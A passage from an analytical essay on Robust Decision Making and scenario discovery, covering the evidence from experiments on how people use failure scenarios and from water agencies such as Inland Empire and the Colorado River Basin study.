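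In an article by Carroll, the researchers say that planning with a few conventional scenarios may miss much of the complexity, but that exploring thousands or millions of futures is often impractical for decision makers. They hope to avoid both problems. A storyline is easier to follow than a large set of runs, and analysts can use the framework to check whether a drought is serious under several definitions of harm or only one. Someone still has to choose the definitions and decide which droughts to describe, so a vivid storyline may not be typical.

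Analysts can also postpone choosing the pass mark. Bonham suggests mapping the full range of outcomes instead of labeling each run a pass or a failure, so that people set their goals after they see what is achievable. This would have exposed the ties at Lake Mead early, but it also lets anyone with a favorite plan argue for whichever pass mark favors that plan.

### Changing the model itself

An analyst needs more than one model to test a choice of equation, such as the choice of climate damage equation that affected Robalino and Lempert's result.

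*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across an unusually large set of models. The researchers assembled 100 versions of an integrated assessment model, which links the economy to the climate, from components in the published literature. They calculated the best climate policy for each version and ranked the 100 policies by minimax regret. Accounting for disagreement among the models in this way favored faster emissions cuts.

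This tests structure better than any search over the inputs of one model, but it also depends on the researchers' choices. Within each version, they assigned probabilities to the uncertain inputs and averaged over them, treating only the choice among versions as deeply uncertain. If people also disagree about one of those inputs, averaging hides the disagreement. Under minimax regret, a single extreme version out of 100 can also determine a policy's largest regret and therefore its rank.

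*Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) observes that climate policy modelers often analyze uncertainty but rarely use that analysis directly to design robust policies.

### Can people correct the choices later?

Defenders of RDM can accept all of these results and reply that the analyst's choices need not be final. Ranges and pass marks are written down, so people can dispute them and the analyst can rerun the model. Reed explains that analysts treat all futures alike at the start and leave judgments about which are relevant or likely to later discussions with the people affected. Kalra and colleagues say that such methods put decision makers "back in the driver's seat".

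The reply is most convincing for changes that need no new runs. A board member who thinks rainfall will not increase can ask the analyst to exclude the runs in which it does, which raises plan P's failure rate from 25 to 50 percent. The analyst can also reweight the runs to reflect a correlation or a different view of the probabilities, and can change the pass mark just as easily if they have kept the original outcomes as well as the labels.

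The analyst can narrow a range this way but cannot widen it, because no runs exist beyond its limits. That is a good reason to follow Reis and Shortridge and start with wide ranges. But narrowing discards runs quickly. If people halve the ranges of five inputs, only about one run in 32 remains, so an ensemble of 1,000 shrinks to about 31, far too few for scenario discovery.

Other corrections take longer. Bonham notes that one earlier robustness analysis of the Colorado River took two months of continuous computing. Bonham says people can participate only if they can interpret how policies, futures and outcomes are related, and if analysts can repeat the work in response to their comments. If a new set of runs takes eight weeks and the board next meets in three, it will probably vote using results from the first set.

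The Colorado results point to a more basic difficulty, which is that people can object only to choices they notice. Scenario discovery directs their attention to the few inputs that define the failure scenario, and an important input may not be among them if the analyst gave it too narrow a range. Later discussion of how likely the scenario is would not reveal the omission. The briefing should therefore list every input with its range, including those that seemed not to matter.

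Even a full list helps only with inputs that people can judge. Members of the water board may know that a 10 percent limit on the loss of river flow is too optimistic, because they remember a worse year, but they are unlikely to know whether a coefficient for water exchange between soil and aquifer should stop at 0.3 or 0.6. An AI system that can rerun its simulation overnight removes the delay, but the board still has to know which rerun to request.

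The board could instead ask for the whole analysis to be run under two or three sets of ranges, chosen by people who disagree, and compare the results. In *From climate risk to action*, Babich Morrow (2025) argues that planners should test how sensitive the decision is to uncertain inputs, not only how sensitive the risk estimate is. If the share of failures moves from 25 to 50 percent but the same plan still ranks first, the board can still choose it.

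How much stability the board needs depends on what it wants to do with the results. Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona (2024) distinguish five purposes, including choosing between policies and adapting a system over time, in *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis*, a review of scenario discovery and related techniques. A board choosing between plans needs the order of the leading candidates to stay the same. If it is choosing signposts, it needs the same inputs and thresholds to keep appearing, but Quinn and colleagues found that the most important inputs can change with the set of futures.

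## Experiments on how people use failure scenarios

Even a stable failure scenario is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Experiments can fairly easily show that a briefing changes people's choices. To show that it improves those choices, researchers also need a standard of success independent of the model behind the briefing, and most have lacked one.

Experiments of either kind are scarce. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) calls them "extremely rare" in research on scenario planning, an older practice in which people discuss a few contrasting stories about the future. Andrew Parker, a behavioral scientist at RAND, gave some reasons in a talk reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios*: few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive,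 and their work is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

### Choosing a policy for a fishery

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment closest to RDM. Participants used a computer dashboard to recommend a fishery management strategy that had to serve both economic and environmental goals. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two versions of the dashboard. The forecast version showed how likely different outcomes were, while the scenario version showed several distinct futures without probabilities.

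The policies could be combined into 79 possible strategies. Participants could explore 18 of these, all with relatively high expected value. The researchers had designed five of the 18 to perform well over a wide range of futures, so someone choosing at random would pick one of these robust strategies 28 percent of the time.

The two groups explored the options in similar ways, and equal numbers found strategies with high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the attention the scenario group paid to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it. Only the forecast group received actual probabilities, which, according to Parker, did not appear to help them.

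Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the display very probably caused the difference. But the result doesn't separate the benefit of scenario discovery from the benefit of showing people several futures in any form. Whether the scenario group chose better depends on the robustness criterion. The groups did about equally well by expected value, and only someone who cares about performance across the whole range of futures would prefer the scenario group's choices.

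The standard of success came from the same model that the participants were using. According to *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a project outline from the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions, the plan was to tell participants that scientists disagreed about the fishery's sustainable yield, the catch that boats can take each year without depleting the stock. The model would favor an adaptive strategy that met the conflicting goals under many assumptions, and a participant who found that strategy would have made the "correct" decision.

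Suppose, though, that the model leaves out boats' ability to keep finding shoals as fish become scarce. In the actual fishery, catches would stay high until the stock was nearly gone, so a strategy that waits for falling catches before tightening limits would react too late. The dashboard would still show that strategy doing well in every scenario. Participants who closely examined the worst cases would presumably choose it more often, as they did in the real experiment, and the fishery would collapse.

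At Parker's talk, Lisa Wainger, who chaired the Delta Independent Science Board in California, suggested that if people choose robust plans because they treat improbable scenarios as likely, the method involves "a little bit of a manipulation of your audience", though perhaps a beneficial one. Parker replied that the researchers had told participants that the scenarios were not necessarily equally likely. He said that people who explored the robust strategies found they could guard against unlikely but frightening outcomes at little extra cost. That is a good reason to choose a robust plan, provided the model's estimate of that cost is accurate.

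### Aids that made people less cautious

People can also pay too much attention to worst cases. *Aided and unaided decisions with imprecise probabilities in the domain of losses* (Budescu, Broomell and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which participants could lose by drawing balls from an urn whose contents they knew only roughly. Participants preferred safe actions even when these were expensive, and this preference grew stronger as the range of possible probabilities widened. The researchers call this vagueness avoidance.

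In a hypothetical example, an urn holds 100 balls, between 30 and 50 of them red, and drawing a red ball costs $100. The expected loss is therefore between $30 and $50. A person who assumes the middle of the range would pay up to $40 to avoid the draw, while someone who applies maximin to the expected losses would pay up to $50. If the urn may hold from 10 to 70 red balls, the first person would still pay up to $40, but the second would pay up to $70.

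Budescu and colleagues compared two decision aids. One calculated the expected value of each action from probability distributions that participants supplied. The other, which was closer to RDM, showed how each action's expected value varied over the whole range of plausible probabilities. Both aids reduced vagueness avoidance, and the type of aid affected how people approached the problem. Participants' choices fitted the maximin rule, but a model in which people infer a probability and maximize expected value also predicted them well, especially when the range was narrow or people had an aid.

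So showing people a range of possibilities made them less cautious here, while in the fishery experiment it drew their attention to the worst cases. But Gong and colleagues compared scenarios with forecasts, and Budescu and colleagues compared an aid with no aid. A water board that sees a failure scenario might spend more on protection than it would after reading a forecast, but less than if it had only heard that the future was very uncertain.

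The urn also made one part of the problem easier than it is for a water board. Participants were given a range of plausible probabilities, and a simple draw determined their losses. A water board has to consider whether its range is right and whether its model omits another way losses could occur.

### What people like to read

In two experiments using the output of scenario discovery itself, Parker and colleagues tested how people responded to rotated inputs, the weighted sums of the original inputs that PCA-PRIM produces. A box defined by rotated inputs can be simpler and more accurate than an ordinary one. Participants preferred the rotated version, but mainly when the inputs it combined were conceptually similar.

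Rainfall and river flow, for example, combine naturally into "wetter or drier", but a weighted sum of rainfall and interest rates has no everyday name, even if it predicts failure better. In his talk, Parker advised accepting a slightly less than optimal rotation if it matches the original inputs more closely. This loses some coverage or density, and analysts should report how much, because readers who see only the more natural version can't tell what it leaves out.

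The researchers also interviewed experts about scenarios written by people and scenarios derived by a computer. The experts found the written ones easier to understand and most useful for deciding what an analysis should include. They thought the computed ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options. An agency could reasonably use both, starting with written scenarios and turning to computed ones when it has plans to compare.

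These findings help analysts design a briefing that people will read, but people's opinion of a briefing poorly predicts its effect on their decisions, as an experiment with a known right answer shows.

### When scenarios made decisions worse

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey invented sales records for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand for each product and decided how many units of it to make, up to 750 units in total across all six. Demand for every product varied at random around 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast.

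One group received only the sales records. The other two also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in mild or strong language. The optimistic scenario for one phone mentioned good reviews, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with a supplier.

| Measure | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecast error (units) | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
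| Average chance of meeting all demand for a product (%) | 44.9 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| Expected total sales (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |
| Rating of scenarios as useful for forecasting (1 to 5) | – | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The students who read scenarios had forecast errors about 40 percent larger than those who did not, and they made worse production decisions, yet they rated the scenarios as useful. Forecasting software had an average error of only 10.7 units. When the researchers replaced each student's forecast with the software's and kept the student's adjustment for production, the three groups' decisions no longer differed significantly. This suggests that poor forecasts caused the poor decisions.

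The students seem to have paid attention mainly to the scenario that matched the latest sales figure. People who extend a graph by eye already give the last point too much weight. Each extra unit of demand in the final week raised the forecast by about 1.1 units without scenarios and about 1.5 units with them. If sales had just gone up, students apparently took the optimistic scenario as a reason to believe the rise was real and discounted the pessimistic one.

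Two opposing scenarios may also fail to balance each other in other ways. In two further experiments, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming a best or worst case came true. The forecasts were more extreme when people had also seen the opposite scenario. A board might similarly imagine a failure as worse if it also reads a description of success.

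The production experiment shows that people can find scenarios helpful even when the scenarios make their decisions worse, which weakens any argument for a planning method that rests on users' satisfaction. It does not show that failure scenarios harm planning. The test was harsh because the stories had no connection to the process that generated demand. In a real company, a dispute with a supplier would be relevant, and a manager who ignored it could do badly. The participants were also students forecasting one week ahead, and a short story about a phone differs from numerical limits drawn from thousands of model runs.

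### Experts who changed their minds

Practicing managers might be harder to mislead than students. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied three workshops at US transportation agencies, where invited experts assessed real proposals for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The experts included company owners, transportation executives and government planners. The workshops used scenarios that people had written, not failure scenarios from a model.

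Each expert filled in a questionnaire before the workshop and then read one scenario. At the workshop, a group of 10 to 15 people discussed that scenario and used poker chips to vote on how useful each investment would be in it. The experts answered the questionnaire again, heard the other groups' conclusions after lunch, and answered it a third time. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random within each type of employer, but the agencies needed everyone's advice, so the study had no control group without scenarios.

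At an ocean port, 71 percent of experts' judgments about investments changed after they had worked with one scenario, and the changes tended to match the group's view of each investment in that scenario. Among changed judgments about investments the group had found useful, 63 percent became more favorable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgments. Among those about investments the group had found wasteful, 69 percent became less favorable, compared with 53 percent of all changed judgments. Part of this pattern reflects experts being consistent with their own votes, which had determined which investments counted as useful.

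Experts with years of experience adjusted their advice to fit a randomly assigned scenario, so two who began with the same opinion of a new rail line could end up disagreeing. The region will have only one future, so if both were advising on that future, they cannot both have moved closer to the right answer. Some may have answered as if their assigned scenario were certain to happen, which would make the change in their advice less of an error.

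The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether experts came to prefer flexible investments. Twenty-seven experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, once before the workshop and again after seeing several scenarios.

| Strategy | Choices before | Choices after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build specific projects (least flexible) | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
| 2. | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
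| 3. | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| 4. Allocate funds to the type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

The shift toward flexibility is substantial, although the experts still chose the least flexible strategy half the time. The evidence is weaker than 351 independent pairs of answers would be, because each expert supplied 13 pairs and one person's answers tend to be alike. There was no control group, so a day of discussion with colleagues might also explain some of the change. Flexibility looks attractive whenever the scenarios differ greatly, even if none of them resembles what will happen.

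Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. At the port, their average confidence was 81 percent both before and after the workshop, although 69 percent of individual judgments had changed. Earlier experiments with students conflicted. As Phadnis and colleagues recount, Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after using scenarios, while Kuhn and Sniezek found in 1996 that psychology students became more confident. Derbyshire and colleagues report failing to reproduce Schoemaker's finding. In 402 of 408 cases in the production experiment, students underestimated how much demand varied, and scenarios made no significant difference.

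Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work through the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events alone. Parker's example is a "hot urbanized future", which may feel more likely than a hot future even though it cannot be. A failure scenario with three conditions is also a combination of events. If the conditions are independent and each has a 40 percent chance, all three will occur only about 6 percent of the time. The failed replications count against this explanation of how scenario planning works, but people reading a briefing could still commit the fallacy, so analysts should warn them about it.

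### Could anyone have noticed a faulty model?

Participants in the fishery experiment could explore the model's results on a dashboard, but the model omitted the behavior of shoals. More time with the dashboard would not have revealed the omission, because every scenario came from the same equations. To discover it, participants would have needed some knowledge of fishing or independent records of the stock.

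The researchers did not measure whether participants could detect such a fault. Gong and colleagues recorded which strategies people explored and chose, Parker and colleagues recorded preferences and opinions, and Phadnis and colleagues recorded recommendations and confidence. A participant who understood the model's weaknesses could have given the same answers as one who trusted it completely.

The production experiment comes closest to testing whether people notice faults in a scenario, though its designers had a different purpose. The scenarios were irrelevant to the numbers the students had to predict, and a careful student might have suspected this from the 20 weeks of sales, which went up and down without a trend. The students gave the scenarios an average of 4.2 out of 5 for realism. But nobody had asked them to look for faults, and people who know that a briefing may be wrong might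 read it more critically.

Experts do resist some scenarios. At the port, those who had been completely certain of a judgment changed it only 37 percent of the time after using one scenario, and the first workshop had almost the same result. This resistance would protect a decision if the experts were certain because they knew something the scenario's designers had missed, but would harm it if they were merely stubborn. Phadnis and colleagues could not tell which was true, because nobody will know for decades which investments were wise. The measured resistance is also somewhat too high, because experts who were already completely certain could not report becoming more certain.

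Outsiders can sometimes challenge the range of each input to a model, but the wording of the question affects how extreme their answers are. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked people for extreme high and low values of outcomes such as deaths from further waves of coronavirus in the United Kingdom. Some were asked for extreme values that were still "probable", others for "plausible" ones and others for "surprising" ones. "Probable" and "plausible" produced similar values, and a follow-up analysis found that participants understood the two words in much the same way. "Surprising" produced more extreme values.

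RDM analysts often describe their ranges as plausible. If they ask a water board whether a range covers every plausible river flow, members may consider only flows they think probable and approve a range that is too narrow. Asking what flow would surprise them should widen the range. Wider ranges are easier to correct later, though not necessarily more accurate.

An experiment could test whether scenarios improve decisions when the model might be wrong. Researchers would build a realistic simulation of a fishery, keep it hidden, and use it only to score participants' choices. They would then make two simpler models, one sound and one with an important omission, and randomly give each participant a forecast or a set of scenarios from one of them. In a hypothetical example, participants choose between strategies A and B, and only B works in the hidden fishery. B performs better in the sound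 model, but the omission makes A perform better in the faulty one.

| Model behind the briefing | Choose the model's favored strategy after a forecast | Choose it after scenarios | Change in share choosing B, the strategy that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (favors B) | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Faulty (favors A) | 40% | 60% | −20 points |

Scenarios shift the choice by the same amount in both rows, but they improve it only in the first, where the model is sound. Researchers who tested only the sound model would conclude that scenarios improve choices.

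The researchers could also ask participants whether they thought anything important was missing from the model. They would need answers from both the group shown the faulty model and the group shown the sound one, because someone who distrusts every model will doubt the faulty one too. If 50 percent of people doubted the faulty model and 45 percent doubted the sound one, their doubts would be almost no help in identifying the faulty model. The researchers could give some participants an independent record, such as a research vessel's survey of fish numbers, to test whether outside evidence helps them tell the models apart.

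## Evidence from water agencies and public planning

Public agencies have applied RDM to real plans since the mid-2000s. Unlike volunteers who recommend a strategy for an imaginary fishery in an experiment, a water agency has to pay for what it chooses. Records of such cases can show whether the method is practical and whether anyone acts on the results. They are much weaker evidence that the resulting plans are better, because nobody knows what the same agency would have done without the analysis.

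### The Inland Empire workshops

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, east of Los Angeles, served about 800,000 people in the mid-2000s and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025. More than half of its water came from the ground, about a third from imports and 1 percent from recycled wastewater. Under its 2005 plan, the agency would use 75 percent more groundwater by 2025 and recycle more than six times as much wastewater. Its planners were confident that the plan would work in the climate of past decades but had not yet considered a different one.

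In 2006, the agency joined a RAND study funded by the National Science Foundation. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the first three of the study's four workshops, and Knopman, Lempert and colleagues (2008) describe the fourth. The participants included the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community members.

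RAND's team built a simulation of the region's water supply and demand that matched the agency's plans and assumptions. Climate scientists then combined the results of 21 global climate models. The combined results suggested that by 2030 summers would be up to 2 degrees Celsius warmer, and that winter precipitation might rise by about 10 percent but was more likely to fall, by as much as 20 percent. The scientists rearranged local weather records into hundreds of possible sequences of future weather that followed these trends.

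The first three workshops compared traditional scenarios, a probabilistic forecast and scenario discovery as ways of presenting the uncertainty. For the traditional scenarios, the team combined two climates with two outcomes for the agency's recycling and groundwater goals. *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) gives the share of years with shortages in each case.

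| Climate | Agency meets its goals | Agency misses its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly warmer and wetter | 0% | 0% |
| Hotter and drier | 19% | 42% |

To make the forecast, the researchers gave more weight to climate models that reproduced the past well and agreed with the others. They also asked planners and community members how likely the agency was to meet its goals. In *Embracing Uncertainty*, a collection of interviews with water agencies, Raucher and Raucher (2015) report that the forecast put the chance of a shortage at only 7 percent if the agency met its goals. The participants rejected this approach early on because they did not believe the probabilities.

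For scenario discovery, the team tested the plan in 200 futures. A future counted as a failure if the total cost through 2040 was more than $3.75 billion in present value, about 20 percent above the expected cost if all the agency's assumptions held. The total included the cost of supplying water and of any shortages, which the team priced at about 2.5 times the current cost of imported water. In one bad future, supply cost $3.4 billion and shortages cost $1.9 billion. With the shortage price halved, that future would still have failed at $4.35 billion, but some futures closer to the threshold would have passed.

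The plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures. The statistical search returned three conditions that together made high costs likely:

- a large decline in precipitation
- a strong effect of climate change on imported water
- a reduction in the water that seeps naturally into the local groundwater basin

Lempert states in his slides that these factors "explain" 70 percent of the failures. If this means coverage, about 84 of the expensive futures met all three conditions and 36 did not. The slides do not give the density, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 80 affordable futures met the same conditions.

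RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) adds that the team used only futures in which precipitation declined. A participant could therefore have heard both that the plan had a 7 percent chance of a shortage and that it failed in 60 percent of futures. The figures are consistent because the first applies if the agency meets its goals and includes wetter climates, while the second is based on cost and excludes those climates. But a participant who heard only one figure would have formed a very different impression of the plan depending on which one it was.

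### Updating the plan

The team next compared the original plan with eight alternatives. Four added measures immediately and then never changed. The other four were adaptive, and their signpost was the average surplus of available supply over demand in the previous five years. If that surplus fell below a set level, the agency would promote more efficient water use and capture more storm water to refill its groundwater.

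Allowing the original plan to adapt in this way reduced failures from 120 to about 30. A plan that added efficiency measures immediately but was never updated had fewer failures than the adaptive plan, and adopting every measure immediately eliminated almost all failures.

The agency estimated that many local measures, including efficiency, would be cheaper than imported water in the future, so acting early would save money as well as reduce risk. The model left out some burdens, mainly staff time and political capital. For many other agencies, protection against drought costs extra, which makes the choice much harder.

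The fall from 120 to 30 also depends on the simulated agency always noticing a low reserve and acting on it. A real board might argue for years over whether climate change or bad luck caused the low reserve, or might delay an unpopular measure until after an election. The simulation estimates how much a signpost helps when the agency responds to it, but cannot show how often a real agency would respond.

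### What the participants thought

RAND surveyed the participants during the workshops. Lempert summarizes their opinions of two of the approaches.

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

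Participants found scenario discovery more useful for planning, but no better for generating ideas to improve the plan, which is one of its main purposes. They also strongly disagreed that it was easy to explain. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to produce short statements for busy people, though participants may have been judging the whole analysis, including its graphs, rather than the three conditions alone. Raucher and Raucher report that decision makers found the scatter plots and histograms hard to interpret and needed a consultant to explain them.

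After the fourth workshop, the survey asked how people's views had changed:

- 35 percent said the consequences of bad climate change now seemed more serious
- 40 percent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely than they had believed
- 75 percent rated the planners' ability to plan for and manage the effects more highly

Lempert gives percentages but not the number of people who answered. If 20 people answered, the first percentage represents seven of them, and the true share for the third could plausibly be anywhere from half to nine tenths. Some of the people rating the planners' ability were managers and technical staff at the agency. There was also no comparison group.

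The second figure is puzzling because RDM is not meant to estimate how likely a bad outcome is. Some participants may have learned from the climate projections that a drier future was more probable than they had thought. Others may have taken "120 of 200" as a probability, even though all those futures were dry by design. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Accounts of what the agency decided

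According to Lempert, the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency in the near term and monitor and adapt later. Raucher and Raucher, who interviewed Richard Atwater, the agency's general manager during the study, give a less consistent account. They write that decision makers used the RDM results to expand and speed up their investments in recycled water and groundwater desalination. But they also write that the agency chose traditional scenario planning for its future work, partly because RDM was harder and more expensive, and partly because the additional analysis had not affected the final decision.

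Both statements could be true if the agency already favored these investments and the analysis made them easier to defend. RAND's brief supports this reading. It says the agency used the results to show other organizations the benefits of its existing plan and to explain why it should go further. Atwater was unsure whether support had grown because of the results or because a respected organization had led the discussions, and told the interviewers that the process mattered more than the analytic tool.

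The agency also complained that when the analysts widened the search to more than 2,000 futures with a greater range of uncertainties, they could not find a small set of conditions that accounted for the failures. The agency wanted a few signposts and had little use for a long list of threats. The result may have been statistically correct, since a few conditions cannot describe the failures of a plan that can fail in many ways. It also means that the three conditions found in the 200 futures depended partly on which uncertainties the analysts had included.

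### The Colorado River Basin study

A few years later, the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages major dams on the Colorado River, used RDM on a much larger problem. The bureau worked with the seven states that share the river on a study, completed in 2012, of how supply and demand might diverge by 2060. The team began with ordinary scenario planning. It added RDM because it could not tell from a handful of scenarios which combinations of conditions would cause trouble, and because so many parties wanted their own concerns addressed.

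The analysts started with 1,959 possible sequences of river flow from four sources:

| Source of the flows | Sequences | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements since 1906 | 103 | 5.3% |
| Tree rings and other evidence of earlier climates | 1,244 | 63.5% |
| A blend of the two | 500 | 25.5% |
| Climate model projections | 112 | 5.7% |

They combined each sequence with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate after 2026, which made 23,508 futures. Measures of success covered water deliveries, electric power, water quality, flood control, recreation and wildlife.

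One result was the percentage of futures in which the system missed each objective. If all futures count equally, the tree-ring record has 11 times as much influence on that percentage as the climate models. This imbalance comes from the number of sequences each source could supply, not from which source is the better guide to the coming decades. The later sampling test on the Upper Colorado shows that such imbalances can matter, because different sets of futures gave different answers.

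Scenario discovery is less sensitive to this problem when a real threshold separates success from failure. Raucher and Raucher report two failure scenarios, each with two conditions on the river's annual flow.

| Failure | Long-term average flow | Average flow in the driest eight years | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little water passes Lee Ferry, the dividing point between the Upper and Lower Basins | More than 8% below the past century's average | Below about 11 million acre-feet | 87% of futures that meet both conditions fail |
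| Lake Mead falls too low | Below 15 million acre-feet | Below 13 million acre-feet | 86% of failing futures meet both conditions |

The two percentages measure different things. The 87 percent is density, the share of futures meeting the conditions that have a deficit, so a state official who sees those conditions develop has good reason to expect one. The 86 percent is coverage, the share of futures with Lake Mead too low that meet the conditions identified for the lake. It does not show how often the lake stays high enough under those conditions. A briefing that gave both numbers without explaining the difference would mislead most readers.

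Lake Mead is at risk when flows are only below their historical average, while a deficit at Lee Ferry requires a decline beyond anything in the past century. Water managers could debate both conditions without knowing how the simulation worked. But a long-term average and the driest eight years of a half century are fully known only afterwards, so they are hard to use as warnings. The team therefore chose separate signposts based on conditions that managers could observe at the time. In the simulation, crossing one of these thresholds triggered the next measure on a list of ways to save water or increase supply. The analysts tested four such lists and compared their costs and results.

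### What the seven states agreed to

Raucher and Raucher's account of the study draws on an interview with James Prairie, a hydrologic engineer at the bureau. The bureau considered RDM a success that had won "buy-in" from all seven states. It also changed many of RAND's technical terms in its own report because people found them confusing.

The states had accepted a way of describing the river's weaknesses, but they had not agreed on who should receive less water. The bureau did not use RDM to recommend specific actions, and it thought the method would need more outreach and support before the states accepted it as their main basis for decisions. RDM helped the states put off their argument over assumptions, as Kalra and colleagues recommend, but the study did not produce a decision.

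The study treated the operating rules after 2026 as an uncertainty, alongside rainfall and demand, although for the participants they were partly a choice. Guidelines from 2007, which were due to expire in 2026, impose cuts on the Lower Basin when Lake Mead falls below 1,075 feet. The study tested what would happen if the guidelines continued and if operations returned to the arrangement without them. This is reasonable for an analyst who cannot predict a negotiation, but it left out the possibility of a new agreement among the states.

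Evan Bloom later extended the analysis in *Changing Midstream* (2015). *Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert 2017) summarizes the results, which cover about 24,000 futures and include different political responses to a crisis. Bloom grouped the futures by the size of the response they would require, from business as usual, through two levels of adaptation, to a transformation of how people use the river. A map shows which strategy a person should prefer, given how probable they think the mildest and most severe groups are. People with different expectations can find their own position on it, as they can on Robalino and Lempert's map of carbon policies. For example, a state that thinks transformation is unlikely can see how confident it would have to be to justify keeping the current rules.

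*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, by Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, lists the Colorado study among the "successfully employed" examples of DMDU. Others are regional flood planning in New Zealand, national flood and water planning in the Netherlands, and Costa Rica's use of RDM to evaluate its commitments under the Paris climate agreement. The list is good evidence that governments on several continents have found these methods worth trying. However, the article does not define success, and Lempert helped invent RDM.

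### Agencies that kept using it

Repeat use is somewhat better evidence of RDM's value than a favorable survey, because an agency that pays for a second study has usually found some value in the first. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, a wholesaler with 26 member agencies, brought RDM into its 2010 plan. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a further study, finished in early 2020, that the district funded to test its 2015 plan.

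Metropolitan wanted signposts that would show when its planned investments were no longer enough. The analysts ran its planning model thousands of times and found that the range of climate change they considered caused failure only in combination with other problems, such as faster growth in demand or trouble maintaining other supplies. The largest single threat was a significant loss of local water. One combination to monitor was rapid demand growth in the hotter, drier parts of the region together with certain changes in temperature and rainfall. The district concluded that the approach was valuable for choosing what to monitor, though some decision makers had worried that it was too complex.

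When California's Department of Water Resources added RDM to its statewide water plan, it also asked whether climate change was the main uncertainty to worry about. The analysts combined low, medium and high changes in population and land use with 21 climate projections and found that climate was the most important factor. Metropolitan's analysts had found climate change dangerous only in combination with other problems. The two results are compatible because the agencies studied different systems and different ranges of conditions, but for the same reason either result could mislead another agency that relied on it.

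A smaller agency can use a simpler version. *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* (Groves, Bloom and colleagues, 2013) tested the long-term plan of the El Dorado Irrigation District, in the Sierra Nevada foothills, in just over 50 futures that varied the climate, urban growth and the availability of new supplies. If each of these three factors counts as one input, 50 futures give a J of about 3.7, which is above the suggested minimum for covering the space.

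With the historical climate and the new supplies it expected, the district's plan was completely reliable in the west of its territory and 94 percent reliable in the east. Across the wider set of futures, the west was vulnerable mainly if one supply project failed to deliver, regardless of climate or population. The east could run short even with the new supplies if conditions were only slightly drier than in the historical record. Board members can investigate the main risk in the west themselves by looking into contracts and construction, while the risk in the east depends on the weather.

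### Cost, time and habit

Four of the 13 agency accounts that Raucher and Raucher collected involve RDM, and one of those four agencies, Inland Empire, later stopped using it. The 13 agencies were not a representative sample, so they are weak evidence of how many agencies use the method. The interviews are more useful for explaining what hinders its use.

The first obstacle is building a simulation model. Metropolitan had spent 25 years developing its own and could connect RDM to it fairly easily. Brandon Goshi, a manager there, said that starting from scratch would have taken a great deal of money and labor. Raucher and Raucher judged in 2015 that most utilities could not do the computing for RDM themselves. Computers have become much faster since then, but an agency still needs a simulation of its own pipes, wells and customers.

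Even with faster computers, computing demands still limit stress tests of complicated systems. In a 2023 webinar reported in *Navigating the Unknown* (Maven's Notebook), Andrew Schwarz of the California Department of Water Resources said that stress tests often require too much computing for small projects. They can also be impractical for large ones, where a change in water operations must also be run through models of river temperature and fish. Schwarz thought the approach suited broad strategy better than detailed review of a single project, where rules on environmental impact reports already constrain the analysis.

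The method also takes staff time, because people have to decide which uncertainties to include, set up the runs and interpret thousands of results. The department told Raucher and Raucher that it had to start thinking about its 2018 water plan before it had released the previous one. An agency that can barely finish one round of analysis before its deadline will gain little from being able to repeat it.

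Water planners traditionally assume that a system that can handle the conditions in the historical record will also handle future conditions. Many find this habit difficult to break, though its influence is hard to measure. Politics can reinforce the habit. Lempert said in the webinar that some groups oppose adaptive plans because they can lock in a favorable decision now and fear they will have less influence later.

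The department's experience also raises doubts about presenting futures without probabilities. Many of the agencies in the 2015 interviews thought probabilities for climate projections were unhelpful. By 2023, Schwarz was reporting that when the department gave people extreme scenarios with no indication of risk, they ignored the extremes and planned for the middle. The department compromised by using a few scenarios, each with a "level of concern" that shows how extreme it is compared with the others. Local agencies could then choose a level to suit their circumstances, since an agency with several sources of water can take more risk than one with a single source.

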